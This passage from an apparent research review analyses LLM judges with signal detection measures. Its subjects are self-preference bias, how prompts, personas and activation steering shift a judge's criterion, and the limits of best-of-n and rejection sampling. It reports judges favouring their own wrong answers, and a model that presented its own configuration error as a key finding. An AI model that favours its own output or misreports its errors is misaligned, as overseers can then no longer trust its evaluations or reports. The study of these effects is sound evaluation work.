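In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with right answers instead of human preferences: 500 MATH problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the Python exercises of MBPP+. There were eleven open-weight judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The judge saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Chen and colleagues also counted a tie if the judge picked a different answer in each order.

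Models that were better at the tasks preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of .77 to .82. They were also better judges, with correlations of .71 to .90 between task accuracy and judging accuracy on pairs with exactly one right answer. When Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer to a MATH problem in such a pair, that answer was right about 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference was justified.

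That 97% is the share of self-choices that were right, not a hit rate. This share rises as the judge's answers get better, even if H and F stay fixed. In the worked example, the share is 88% if the judge's answers are better in 80% of pairs and 31% if they are better in 20%.

Chen and colleagues report F, which they call "harmful self-preference propensity". For Qwen2.5 72B it was 86% on MATH and 73% on MMLU, compared with 33% and 30% for Llama 3.2 3B. The better a model was at either task, the more often it picked its own answer when that answer was wrong. This trend was weaker on MBPP+.

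They do not report H, and it can't be calculated by combining their tables, because some of the figures can't have come from the same set of verdicts. Against Phi-3.5 on MATH, for example, Qwen2.5 72B is listed as picking its own answer in 100% of the pairs where that answer was wrong, but also as being right in 100% of the pairs where it picked its own answer.

The data still set a lower limit on this judge's hit rate, H. The judge picked the right answer at most 14% of the time when its own was wrong, but 92.4% of the time over all the pairs with one right answer, so H must have been at least 92.4%. Ignoring ties, these rates put c at −1.26 or lower on the usual formula, which is a strong lean toward its own answers. They leave d' very uncertain, since it would be 0.24 if H were .924 and 0.87 if H were .99.

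The 86% is also based on few pairs, because a strong model is rarely wrong when a weak one is right. It is an unweighted average over the seven opponents. F was 100% against five fairly weakopponents, 53% against GPT-4o, and 50% against Mistral Small.

### Hard questions can look like self-preference

In these studies, H comes from questions the judge answered correctly, and F from questions it got wrong, which are harder for it. Suppose a judge has no bias toward either answer. On questions it can answer, its d' is 1.8, which gives an H of .90. On questions it can't answer, its d' is 0, so it guesses, and F is .50. These are the rates in the worked example, where the formula gave a c of −0.64. The formula assumes that sensitivity is the same in both sets of pairs. When it isn't, c can indicate self-favouring in a judge that has none.

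Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise this objection and propose a control for it. They take a question that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer. They then replace that answer with a third model's wrong answer, keep the question and the right answer the same, and record the probability again. In the second comparison the judge has no answer of its own to favour, but the question is just as hard. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

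They applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The excess was statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in their main results, and in many of the others it was zero or negative.

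Judges vary widely around the average. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 family on MMLU. The column for other models' wrong answers is the judge's figure for its own answers minus the published excess.

| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 |
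| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |

All five judges voted for other models' wrong answers about half the time, or slightly less, as expected if they were nearly guessing. The control therefore removes most of the apparent self-preference, but it still grows with model size. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points on the same questions, and Llama 3.2 3B had −12.6. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which also found that more capable models showed as much self-preference as less capable ones, and sometimes more.

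The control depends on the replacement answers being about as bad as the judge's own. This is a reasonable assumption for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Roytburg and colleagues got similar, though noisier, results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Excluding replacements from the judge's own model family also made little difference.

The match in quality is much less certain for summaries. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries, by 23 points on one of the two news datasets and 18 points on the other. This could reflect bias against itself, or it could reflect quality. The replacements came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and a summary can be worse than the one it competes with and still be better than GPT-4's. The labels came from another language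 model, GPT-5, which adds to the doubt. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against Panickssery and colleagues' result.

Where an excess remains, it is a difference in F alone. Qwen2.5 72B's excess on MMLU amounts to a shift of about 0.49 in z-scores, if the average probabilities are treated as rates. If the judge leaned toward its own answers, it should also vote for its own right answers more often than for other models' right answers, by a similar shift, for example 96% against 90%. If there were no such gap, d' would be about 0.35 lower for its own answers, which would mean that its own errors are harder for it to detect. Roytburg and colleagues define both rates but test for bias only on the wrong answers. Showing the judge two identical answers would remove the need to match difficulty.

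Chen and colleagues found that F fell when judges reasoned before giving a verdict, from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5 7B on MATH. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this proposed remedy once they subtracted the same control. On MATH, the excess rose from 9.4 points without reasoning to 18.9 with it for Qwen2.5 7B, and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5 14B. Reasoning may help these judges reject wrong answers in general more than it helps them reject their own wrong answers.

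### Preferring one's own output to better human work

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a report on how well current models do its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

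This finding concerns only false alarms, as does Khullar and colleagues' test with only unsafe patches, so it does not separate sensitivity from self-favouring. Measuring the hit rate would require pairs in which the model's output is the better one, and these must be scarce when no model reaches the standard for employees.

These pairs also set better human work against worse work by the model, so a general preference for model-written text would produce the same result as a preference for the model's own work. Mahdavi and colleagues' comparison of human and machine-written proofs had the same weakness.

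Examples from Epoch's previous round suggest that poor sensitivity could be part of the explanation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the reply length limit too low, so that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge that mistakes its own error for a discovery will rate the report highly even without favoring its own work. Despite having many examples of the house style, Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer made a simple one. If it could not identify what made the example charts good, it may not be able to do so when comparing two charts either.

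The number of tasks also limits precision. The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If a judge preferred its own output on 8 of 11 tasks where the human work was better, the 95% confidence interval for F would run from about .43 to .90, which includes the .50 expected from guessing.

Epoch could separate the explanations by adding two kinds of pairs. Pairing the model's output with worse human drafts would give the hit rate. Replacing the model's output with equally flawed output from another model would show how much of the false-alarm rate depends on whose work it is. A basic charting task from the October round would suit the first purpose. Hong and colleagues dropped it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

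## Experiments that change the grading instructions or the model's threshold

In the invented two-prompt example, the lenient prompt lowered the criterion by 0.8 and did not change sensitivity. If real prompts work this way, a developer can make a self-grading model stricter by changing the prompt, but this won't make the model better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Researchers have tested this on several decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, whether another model's answer is right and whether to use a tool. None of the experiments below calculated both sensitivity and the criterion from a model's verdicts on its own outputs.

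### System prompts and refusals

The largest test is Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of safe and unsafe requests. They wrote 72 system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message, and gave 13 models the same requests under each one. The prompts fall into eight families with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking about unclear ones or relying on evidence. Each family has three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only names the priority, an explicit one states when it applies, and the clearest kind adds what to do when in doubt.

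| What varied | Partial η² for c | Partial η² for d' |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .942 | .914 |
| Prompt family | .286 | .080 |
| Clarity of the prompt | .188 | .014 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain. The models differed greatly in both d' and the criterion. The prompts mostly affected the criterion, and the effect of clarity on d' was not statistically significant.

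Gupta and Tanwisuth count refusal as the positive response. Treating a safe request as a correct output and any reply other than a refusal as approval reverses the sign of c, so negative values again mean lenient. With this convention, c averaged −0.30 under prompts that put refusal first and −0.55 under prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models were more lenient under the second kind. For a model with a d' of 2.4, this shift would raise the share of unsafe requests it doesn't refuse from 18% to 26%, and the share of safe ones from 93% to 96%. Clearer prompts made the models stricter, with c rising from −0.51 for vague prompts to −0.36 for the clearest, while average d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

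The contrast between .286 and .080 comes partly from how d' and c are calculated. Random errors in the two rates enter d' in full, but the formula for c halves them, so a shift of the same size is easier to detect in c. In raw units, the answering and refusing prompts differed by 0.25 in c, and the answering and evidence prompts differed by 0.21 in d' (2.46 against 2.25). The consistency of the criterion effect across models is better evidence for it, since the differences in d' changed direction from model to model.

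Some of the change in d' may not be a change in sensitivity, because the analysis assumes equal spreads. The scoring could also have contributed, because it counts a clarifying question in reply to an unsafe request as a failure to refuse. This may explain why the prompts that encouraged such questions had a fairly low d' of 2.28.

The evidence on frontier models is thin because they were tested on only 28 to 30 requests. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, 8 of them unsafe, prompt family still explained more of the variation in c (.215) than in d' (.060). For the ten open-weight models on the full set of 850, the figures were .360 and .063. More importantly for self-grading, the result may not carry over to a different decision. Developers train models extensively on when to refuse, so instructions may shift refusals more readily than they shift a model's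 verdicts on its own code.

### A cautious prompt that barely moved c

Cacioli got a different result with models answering factual questions. In an exploratory addition to the March 2026 study, Cacioli used system prompts to tell the models to answer liberally or conservatively, but neither prompt produced a graded shift in the criterion. The conservative prompt changed c by −0.01 to −0.11, slightly towards leniency, and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. It also led Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse 10.6% of the questions and Mistral 7B to refuse 8.0%. Cacioli concludes that the prompt disrupted the models' processing instead of cleanly moving a criterion.

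This experiment conflicts with the refusal study less than it appears to. The models gave no verdicts on their answers, and c was calculated from the probability of the words they wrote. The only decision they could make was whether to answer, and the cautious prompt did affect that. The prompt may also have changed the answers themselves, as a change of temperature does, so the fall in d_a could reflect a different set of answers as well as poorer discrimination. The experiment shows why it is a problem to use prompts that change answers and judgments at the same time, and it is weak evidence of how a strict prompt affects a model that reviews finished work.

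### Stricter instructions for judges

Models that judge finished work do respond to such prompts, sometimes with no visible change in accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 judge designs. Each design used a reference answer to grade 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to very hard exam questions. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and no design fell below 92.7%.

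Leniency here is the share of a judge's errors that are wrong approvals. It fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and it fell in nine of the ten models. At the average accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts. With a leniency of 81.3%, about 17 of these are wrong approvals and 4 are wrong rejections. With a leniency of 52.4%, the numbers are 11 and 10. If, for illustration, half of the answers were correct, c would rise from −0.32 to −0.02 and d' would fall from 3.8 to 3.6. Accuracy would stay the same, but the judge would approve about a third fewer wrong answers with the longer prompt.

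The longer prompt also contained more examples, detailed rules and a step-by-step procedure, so the experiment can't show which of these made the judges stricter. Most of the labels came from the judges themselves, because the majority verdict became the label whenever at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed on an answer, as they did for 553 of the 600. A mistake that nearly every judge made would therefore count as correct. The accuracy figure partly measures agreement among the judges, and leniency they all share would not show up in it.

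Changing only the model altered leniency by 23.2 percentage points on average, more than the 18.1 points from changing only the prompt detail. Changing the reasoning effort made no significant difference. At least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong approvals under every design. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that this could be something close to self-preference, since another Gemini model wrote the answers. But a judge that was lenient toward all models' answers would produce the same figure, so testing this would require answers from other developers' models.

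Changing a safety rubric can have a much larger effect on verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had five models judge the safety of the same 200 records of AI agents' actions under both a strict policy and a lenient one. The policies covered the same risks but set different thresholds, for example by replacing "must not" with "should avoid". Between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from unsafe to safe.

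This shows a strong shift in the expected direction, but it does not show that sensitivity stayed constant, because the main results do not include hit and false-alarm rates. A more permissive policy also makes more of the actions acceptable, so some of the extra approvals may be hits under the new policy. The records came from a collection that people had labelled separately under a strict and a lenient standard. In the wider sample, the two labels agreed on half the records and disagreed on the other half. If the 200 records kept that balance, a judge that matched the human labels would have changed about 100 verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141, so at least 41 of its changes would have been on actions that people labelled the same way under both standards.

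As a control, Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators checked that each rewrite was equivalent. Moving the exceptions into a separate section at the front changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the identical prompt. Other prompt experiments need the same control, because a difference between the results of one neutral prompt and one lenient prompt could come from incidental wording rather than leniency. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one frontier-scale judge, changed no more verdicts under the equivalent rewrites than under repeated runs, but it changed 59% of its verdicts when the policy became lenient.

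### Accuracy and agreement can hide the cause

Asking a judge to play a strict or lenient character gives mixed results. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested six such personas on judges with up to 14 billion parameters. The judges graded solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems and were given the reference answers.

| Judge | Length of reply | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
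|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Verdict only | 89.51% | 89.38% | 89.40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict only | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% |
| Phi-4-mini | Verdict only | 88.22% | 86.86% | 86.93% |
| Phi-4-mini | Long reasoning | 87.61% | 75.70% | 86.51% |

The figures are accuracies, so they can't be converted into d' and c. Llama's accuracy could have fallen under the lenient persona because of a shift in the criterion alone. If half of the solutions were correct and the judge started with no bias, its d' would be about 2.2. Lowering c to −1 would then reduce accuracy to 76.5%, because the judge would approve 98% of the correct solutions and 45% of the wrong ones. But a fall in d' from 2.2 to 1.45, with no change in c, would reduce accuracy by the same amount. Laddha and colleagues favour an explanation like the criterion shift, in which weaker judges start grading on whether an attempt is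 reasonable and accept wrong answers. They suggest that the strict persona made Phi-4-mini second-guess correct answers when it reasoned at length. Separate counts of wrong approvals and wrong rejections would test both suggestions.

Stable accuracy is also imperfect evidence that the criterion did not move, because small shifts near the best criterion hardly change accuracy. For a judge like Qwen3 14B, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, moving the criterion 0.1 from the midpoint would lower accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

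Llama 3.1 8B was one of the two models that wrote the solutions, so half of its verdicts were on its own work. The persona results average over both models' solutions. Separating the results by which model wrote the solution would take little work and would show whether the lenient persona had a larger effect when Llama judged its own solutions.

Agreement with people has the same weakness as accuracy. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) had eight models rate the relevance of web passages to search queries from 0 to 3. They kept the scoring rules identical but varied the tone of the surrounding text from rude to deferential. Most judges changed little, but DeepSeek V4 Flash became stricter at both extremes, and its agreement with human assessors (weighted kappa, which corrects for chance) rose from .430 to about .484.

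DeepSeek had begun 0.54 points more generous than the assessors on average, so becoming stricter moved its scores closer to theirs and could raise agreement without better judgment. Across the seven judges without built-in reasoning, agreement tended to rise when a change of tone moved a judge's average score towards the human average and to fall when it moved the score away. The correlation between distance from the human average and agreement was −.68, even when Zhang and Li calculated the two from separate sets of queries. The quality of the rankings, which depends on the order of the scores, changed by at most .011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same politeness would improve agreement more if the human assessors were stricter, and could reduce it if they were more generous.

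Zhang and Li describe this account as observational. The rude prompts also told the judge not to explain itself, so they differed in more than tone. For some judges, the ranking of the passages also changed somewhat, which a uniform shift in severity would not cause.

### The identical-answer test

Measuring false alarms is harder when a judge compares two answers and may declare a tie. One way is to show the judge the same answer twice, so that any preference is a mistake. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) named such preferences after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

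One experiment used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark of better and worse answers. For each question, the judge compared the better answer with an exact copy of it and, separately, with a worse answer of similar length. Each judge did this under a neutral prompt to choose the better answer and under a strict prompt with a higher bar for naming a winner. Under the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of correct choices fell from .824 to .588, and Qwen3.6-35B's fell from .873 to .794. Neither judge ever preferred one of two identical answers under either prompt.

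The results on identical answers therefore can't show why correct choices fell. If the strict prompt had only raised the threshold for naming a winner, false preferences should have fallen too, but there were none to begin with. If it had made the judges worse at comparing answers, the identical pairs might not have shown it, because a judge can recognise two copies of the same text without assessing their quality. The absence of false preferences on exact copies is also little evidence of how often a judge would wrongly prefer one of two equally good answers that are worded differently.

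The mistakes on the unequal pairs are more informative. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which gave 204 verdicts per prompt. The last two columns come from an extension of the earlier model of a choice between two answers. Usami and colleagues do not make this calculation. In the extended model, the judge names a winner only if one answer looks better than the other by more than a threshold k, measured in standard deviations of the evidence for a single answer.

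| Judge and prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong | d' | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 1.33 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 1.66 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 1.35 | 0.19 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the strict prompt's main effect was to turn both right and wrong choices into ties, as a higher threshold would. For Qwen3.6-35B, wrong choices increased, which a higher threshold alone can't cause. With only 102 pairs, however, either drop in d' could be due to chance.

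Under the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of correct choices fell from .873 to .461 with one order of presentation, but only from .775 to .716 with the other. A single threshold applied to both orders would have affected them more evenly, so even the simpler explanation has a problem. Usami and colleagues can't rule out that earlier requests or changes in the serving software contributed, so they treat the cause as unidentified. The rates for two other judges tested on the same questions fell only slightly under the strict prompt, from .907 to .897 and from .892 to .868.

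A smaller, exploratory experiment in the same study used a better control: pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same number of requirements. The strict prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences on those pairs from .258 to 0. On pairs where one answer met one more requirement than the other, it cut correct choices from .940 to .500. Both rates fell, as they would with a stricter criterion. Usami and colleagues do not conclude that sensitivity was unchanged. They point out that finding no significant difference would not establish this, and that it would take an equivalence test, which tests whether the data rule out every change larger than a margin fixed in advance.

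### A preference for the word "no"

A model can also appear strict because it favors a particular answer word. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing their questions about tool use. Their test, FLIPACT, gives each question an evidence score from −3 to +3, with positive scores when the tool would help. They fit a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score. The curve's slope, a, measures sensitivity, and the score at which "yes" reaches 50%, τ, measures the criterion. A positive τ means the model is too reluctant to use the tool.

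Suppose a model's threshold for acting is t and its preference for "no" is worth b points of evidence. The preference raises τ under the usual wording, where "yes" means use the tool, and lowers it under the reversed wording, where "no" does:

τ (usual wording) = t + b

τ (reversed wording) = t − b

Half the sum of the two values is t, the model's threshold for acting, and half their difference is b, its preference for the word "no". A model that scores +3.5 and −3.5 strongly prefers "no" but isn't reluctant to act. A model that scores +2 under both wordings has a high threshold and no word preference. The four models that had seemed cautious mainly because they preferred "no" (three from the Qwen3.5 family, plus GLM-4-32B) had a b between 3 and 4 and a t within one point of zero.

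Dong and colleagues rely more on the sign and ranking of τ than on its exact value because of two limits in the data. In 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined criteria, the share of "yes" answers did not reach 50% at any score, so τ is extrapolated from the fitted curve. Models also responded mainly to whether the score was negative and hardly at all to its size, so they accepted tools that would leave the situation no better about as often as helpful ones.

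### Moving the threshold inside the model

Changing the prompt may change a model's evidence as well as its criterion. Activation steering keeps the prompt the same and adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, the internal values that one layer passes to the next, as the model processes a question. To find those numbers, Dong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a model's own "yes" and "no" answers from its activations, then used the direction that best separated the two answers. Adding more of this direction pushes the model towards acting.

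Dong and colleagues tested five models on When2Call, a benchmark in which models decide whether to call a tool. Steering moved c towards calling the tool in all five. The largest change was in Mistral Small 24B, where c fell from +0.39 to −0.13 and the rate of tool calls rose from 37% to 55% of examples. In three of the five models, steering shifted c at least three times as much as random directions of the same strength did. The small effect in phi-4 disappeared when they chose the strength on half of the examples and measured the effect on the rest.

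Steering is temporary, so Dong and colleagues also built the shift into the weights of four models by distillation. They steered a copy of each model and trained the original to reproduce the copy's answer probabilities without steering. The table shows the results on questions about situations and tools that the training did not include.

| Model | a before | a after | τ before | τ after | Accuracy before | after |
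|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 | .60 | .64 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 | .65 | .70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 | .59 | .61 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 | .59 | .62 |

All four models became more ready to act, although Gemma's shift was just short of significance. None had a significant change in sensitivity, but this is weak evidence of stability for Mistral, whose slope fell by more than a quarter with a wide margin of error. An equivalence test showed that the change in slope was within ±0.12 for Qwen3.5 and Gemma, but it was inconclusive for the other two. The evidence from five other benchmarks is firmer. Dong and colleagues calculated an AUROC from the answer probabilities on these benchmarks, and the change was equivalent to zero within ±.02 for all four models.

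But they had chosen the strength of steering partly for its small effect on sensitivity, so the experiments show only that some shifts in the criterion leave sensitivity nearly intact. As with Witt and colleagues' line illusion, the verdicts also can't show whether steering lowers a model's threshold or raises its evidence for every question.

On FLIPACT, most of the distilled shift was a new preference for "yes", since it changed sign under the reversed wordings. To see whether anything else had carried over, Dong and colleagues trained comparison models to favour "yes" by a fixed amount, then tested these and the distilled models on two benchmarks that don't use the word. For both models tested, the version distilled from a steered copy shifted further than the comparison version. For Qwen3 8B, though, the preference for "yes" alone produced half to three quarters of the shift.

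Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised the slope by about 0.5 to 1.2 in every model and accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points, and it brought τ close to zero. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the other benchmarks.

### A test for self-grading

These experiments suggest a way to test whether a prompt changes a self-grading model's criterion, its sensitivity or both. Researchers should first have the model produce its outputs under ordinary conditions, then have it grade those same outputs under every prompt. An instruction to be careful then could not change the outputs as well as the grades, as it may have done in Cacioli's experiment.

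The set needs many correct and many incorrect outputs, with labels that don't come from the judge or a similar model. The errors should be the model's own, because inserted or random errors are often easier to detect. Running the model on more tasks can supply extra incorrect outputs. Presenting each output as the model's earlier turn would preserve the cue that raised ratings in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. Running a second judge on the same outputs with the same prompts would show whether any leniency is specific to the model that wrote them.

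For each output, the judge should give a verdict and a graded rating, using the same rating scale under every prompt. The ratings yield an ROC curve for each prompt, and the verdicts give the operating point on that curve. If a strict prompt only moves the criterion, its curve will match the neutral prompt's, and its operating point will lie further down and to the left. If the prompt changes sensitivity, the two curves will differ. Verdicts alone can't reliably distinguish these cases when the evidence distributions differ in spread.

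An experiment should include at least neutral, strict and lenient prompts. Each should have several versions with the same meaning and about the same length, and researchers should run some prompts more than once. They can then compare the effect of strictness with the effects of rewording and chance. Half of the versions should reverse the question to reveal any preference for "yes" or "no".

Detecting a change in the criterion takes far fewer outputs than showing that sensitivity stayed the same. In the invented example, with 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, the 95% margin of error for the change between prompts is about ±0.3 for c but ±0.6 for d', assuming the two sets of verdicts are independent. The shift of 0.8 in c is therefore clear, while d' could have risen or fallen by half a standard deviation. Narrowing the margin for d' to ±0.2 would take about 950 outputs of each kind.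 Judging the same outputs under both prompts should reduce that number, because an output that is hard to judge under one prompt is usually hard to judge under the other.

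## What moving the threshold can and cannot repair

Developers can make a judge stricter with a new prompt, a higher cut-off or activation steering. How much this helps depends on what they do with the judge's scores or verdicts.

### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a question, a judge scores them, and the software returns the answer with the highest score. Uniform leniency or strictness does not change which answer is returned, because only the order of the scores matters. If the judge adds two points to every score, for example, the same answer still wins.

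With two answers, the gain depends on the judge only through its AUROC. Suppose a share p of the model's answers to a question are correct. Two draws include one correct and one incorrect answer with probability 2p(1 − p). A random choice would then be right half the time, while the judge is right with a probability equal to its AUROC for that question. The gain in accuracy is therefore

2p(1 − p) × (AUROC − ½)

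This matches the formula derived in *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025). With p = .5 and the AUROC of .738 from the four-step rating example, accuracy rises from 50% to 62%.

Leniency preserves a judge's rankings only if it is the same for every candidate. A model that overrates only its own work can still rank its own answers correctly, but it will place them too high in a pool that includes other models' answers. Leniency also does harm when it pushes many answers to the top of the rating scale, because the judge can't rank tied answers.

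Ties can be very common. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses by Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts. The scale ran from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs tied. Choosing by score achieved only 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice. The scores looked better when measured by their correlation with the reference labels, which was .47 across all responses. But much of that correlation came from prompts where the responses were all good or all bad, which doesn't help in choosing between them. Within prompts, the correlation was .27.

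GPT-5 could tell many of the tied responses apart. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, having it compare two responses directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The set included 500 easy pairs, which raised both the 21% and 61% figures. However, direct comparison did not help in every test with four candidates.

### Accepting or rejecting each answer

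A gate passes or blocks each output, so it depends on both sensitivity and the criterion. The share of approved outputs that are correct is

Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)]

The first two rows of the table below use rates from Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, where the typical judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same d'. The last two rows show what the normal model predicts if Gemini becomes stricter while its d' stays at 1.07. In every row, half of the outputs are correct.

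| Judge | H | F | Outputs approved | Approved outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge | .96 | .75 | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .838 | .465 | 65% | 64% |
| Gemini with c = +1 | .32 | .06 | 19% | 84% |
| Gemini with c = +2 | .07 | .006 | 4% | 93% |

The share of approved outputs that are correct is eight percentage points higher with Gemini's gate, but the gate also blocks 16% of correct outputs, compared with 4% for the typical judge. Since their sensitivity is so similar, a stricter threshold should give the typical judge about the same results. At c = +1, 84% of approved outputs are correct, but the gate blocks two-thirds of the correct outputs. To reach 84% while still approving as many correct outputs as Gemini does now, a judge would need a d' of about 2, which it cannot get by changing the threshold.

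The difference between judges matters much less when most outputs are correct. At the original feedback's base rate of 92.5% correct, 94% of the outputs the typical judge approves are correct, compared with 96% for Gemini.

### How far repeated sampling can go

A strict gate is more practical if the developer can keep drawing answers until the judge approves one, a method called rejection sampling. The average number of draws is one divided by the approval rate, or about 5 at c = +1 and 26 at c = +2. Under the equal-spread normal model, a developer who can make enough draws could get as close to 100% accuracy as they liked by raising the threshold.

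Real scores usually reach their maximum before then. On the four-step scale, the judge gives its top rating to 50% of correct outputs and 16% of incorrect ones. If half of the outputs are correct, 76% of those with the top rating are correct, and the cut-off cannot be made any stricter. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence ratings had the same problem, since only 79% of the answers it rated at 100 were correct.

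Dorner and colleagues prove that the ceiling depends on the slope of the ROC curve where it leaves the bottom left corner. If that slope is m, accuracy on a question approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

as the number of draws grows. In the four-step example, m is .50/.16, or about 3.1, which gives the same 76%. Best-of-n approaches the same ceiling but takes more draws to get there. If the example's rates held for every question, drawing until an answer got the top rating would take three draws on average and reach 76% accuracy at once. Picking the best of three would reach 67%, and the best of ten 75%. Rejection sampling stops when it has a top-rated answer and continues when it doesn't, whereas best-of-n always draws the same number. In return, best-of-n has a predictable cost and can draw all its answers in parallel.

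The gain from the first few draws is a poor predictor of the ceiling. Early gains come from rejecting the worst answers, so they depend on the upper right end of the ROC curve, while the ceiling depends on how reliable the highest scores are. Two judges with the same AUROC will give the same gain from best-of-two but may have very different ceilings.

Dorner and colleagues checked their formulas on individual GSM8K problems, with up to 1,000 sampled answers each, and the predictions were close. On one problem, several judges gave nearly the same accuracy with up to three answers by Qwen3 1.7B, but diverged with more. The same happened over the whole GSM8K test set with Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 32B as judges. Most of these judges graded other models' answers, but Llama 3.2 3B graded its own in one case. There, rejection sampling again beat best-of-n for the same number of draws.

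Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false approvals limit accuracy when the judge has a fixed threshold, as a set of unit tests does. Drawing more samples doesn't make the tests less likely to pass a faulty program. The researchers concluded that a weak model cannot match a sufficiently strong one by resampling. When they counted the harm from false approvals, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

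### Using a different model as the judge

If the problem is low sensitivity, a developer can try another judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to general knowledge. Models checked their own answers, answers by other models in the same family (such as a larger and a smaller Qwen3), and answers by unrelated models. The main measure was "verifier gain", the share of approved answers that are correct minus the accuracy without checking. This is the most that rejection sampling can add at the judge's ordinary threshold. In a test with up to ten attempts per question, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

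The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from models in the same family, and largest between families. Models that were better at the tasks did not gain more from checking themselves. They approved a higher share of their own wrong answers, but a slightly lower share of unrelated models' wrong answers. Judges were more likely to approve a wrong answer if their own solutions resembled those of the model that wrote it, as measured by the similarity of numerical representations of the texts.

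Part of the difference in gain comes from how many answers were correct to begin with, not from who wrote them. A judge with H = .90 and F = .30 adds 25 percentage points when half of the answers are correct but only 6 when 90% are. A strong model has little room to improve its own answers, while its average gain on unrelated models' answers includes many weaker models. The false approvals are better evidence of a weakness in self-grading, though a strong model's errors may be harder for any judge to detect.

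Lu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models often check their work while solving a problem, so any errors left for a second check have already survived the first. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% and 73% of their solutions, respectively, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

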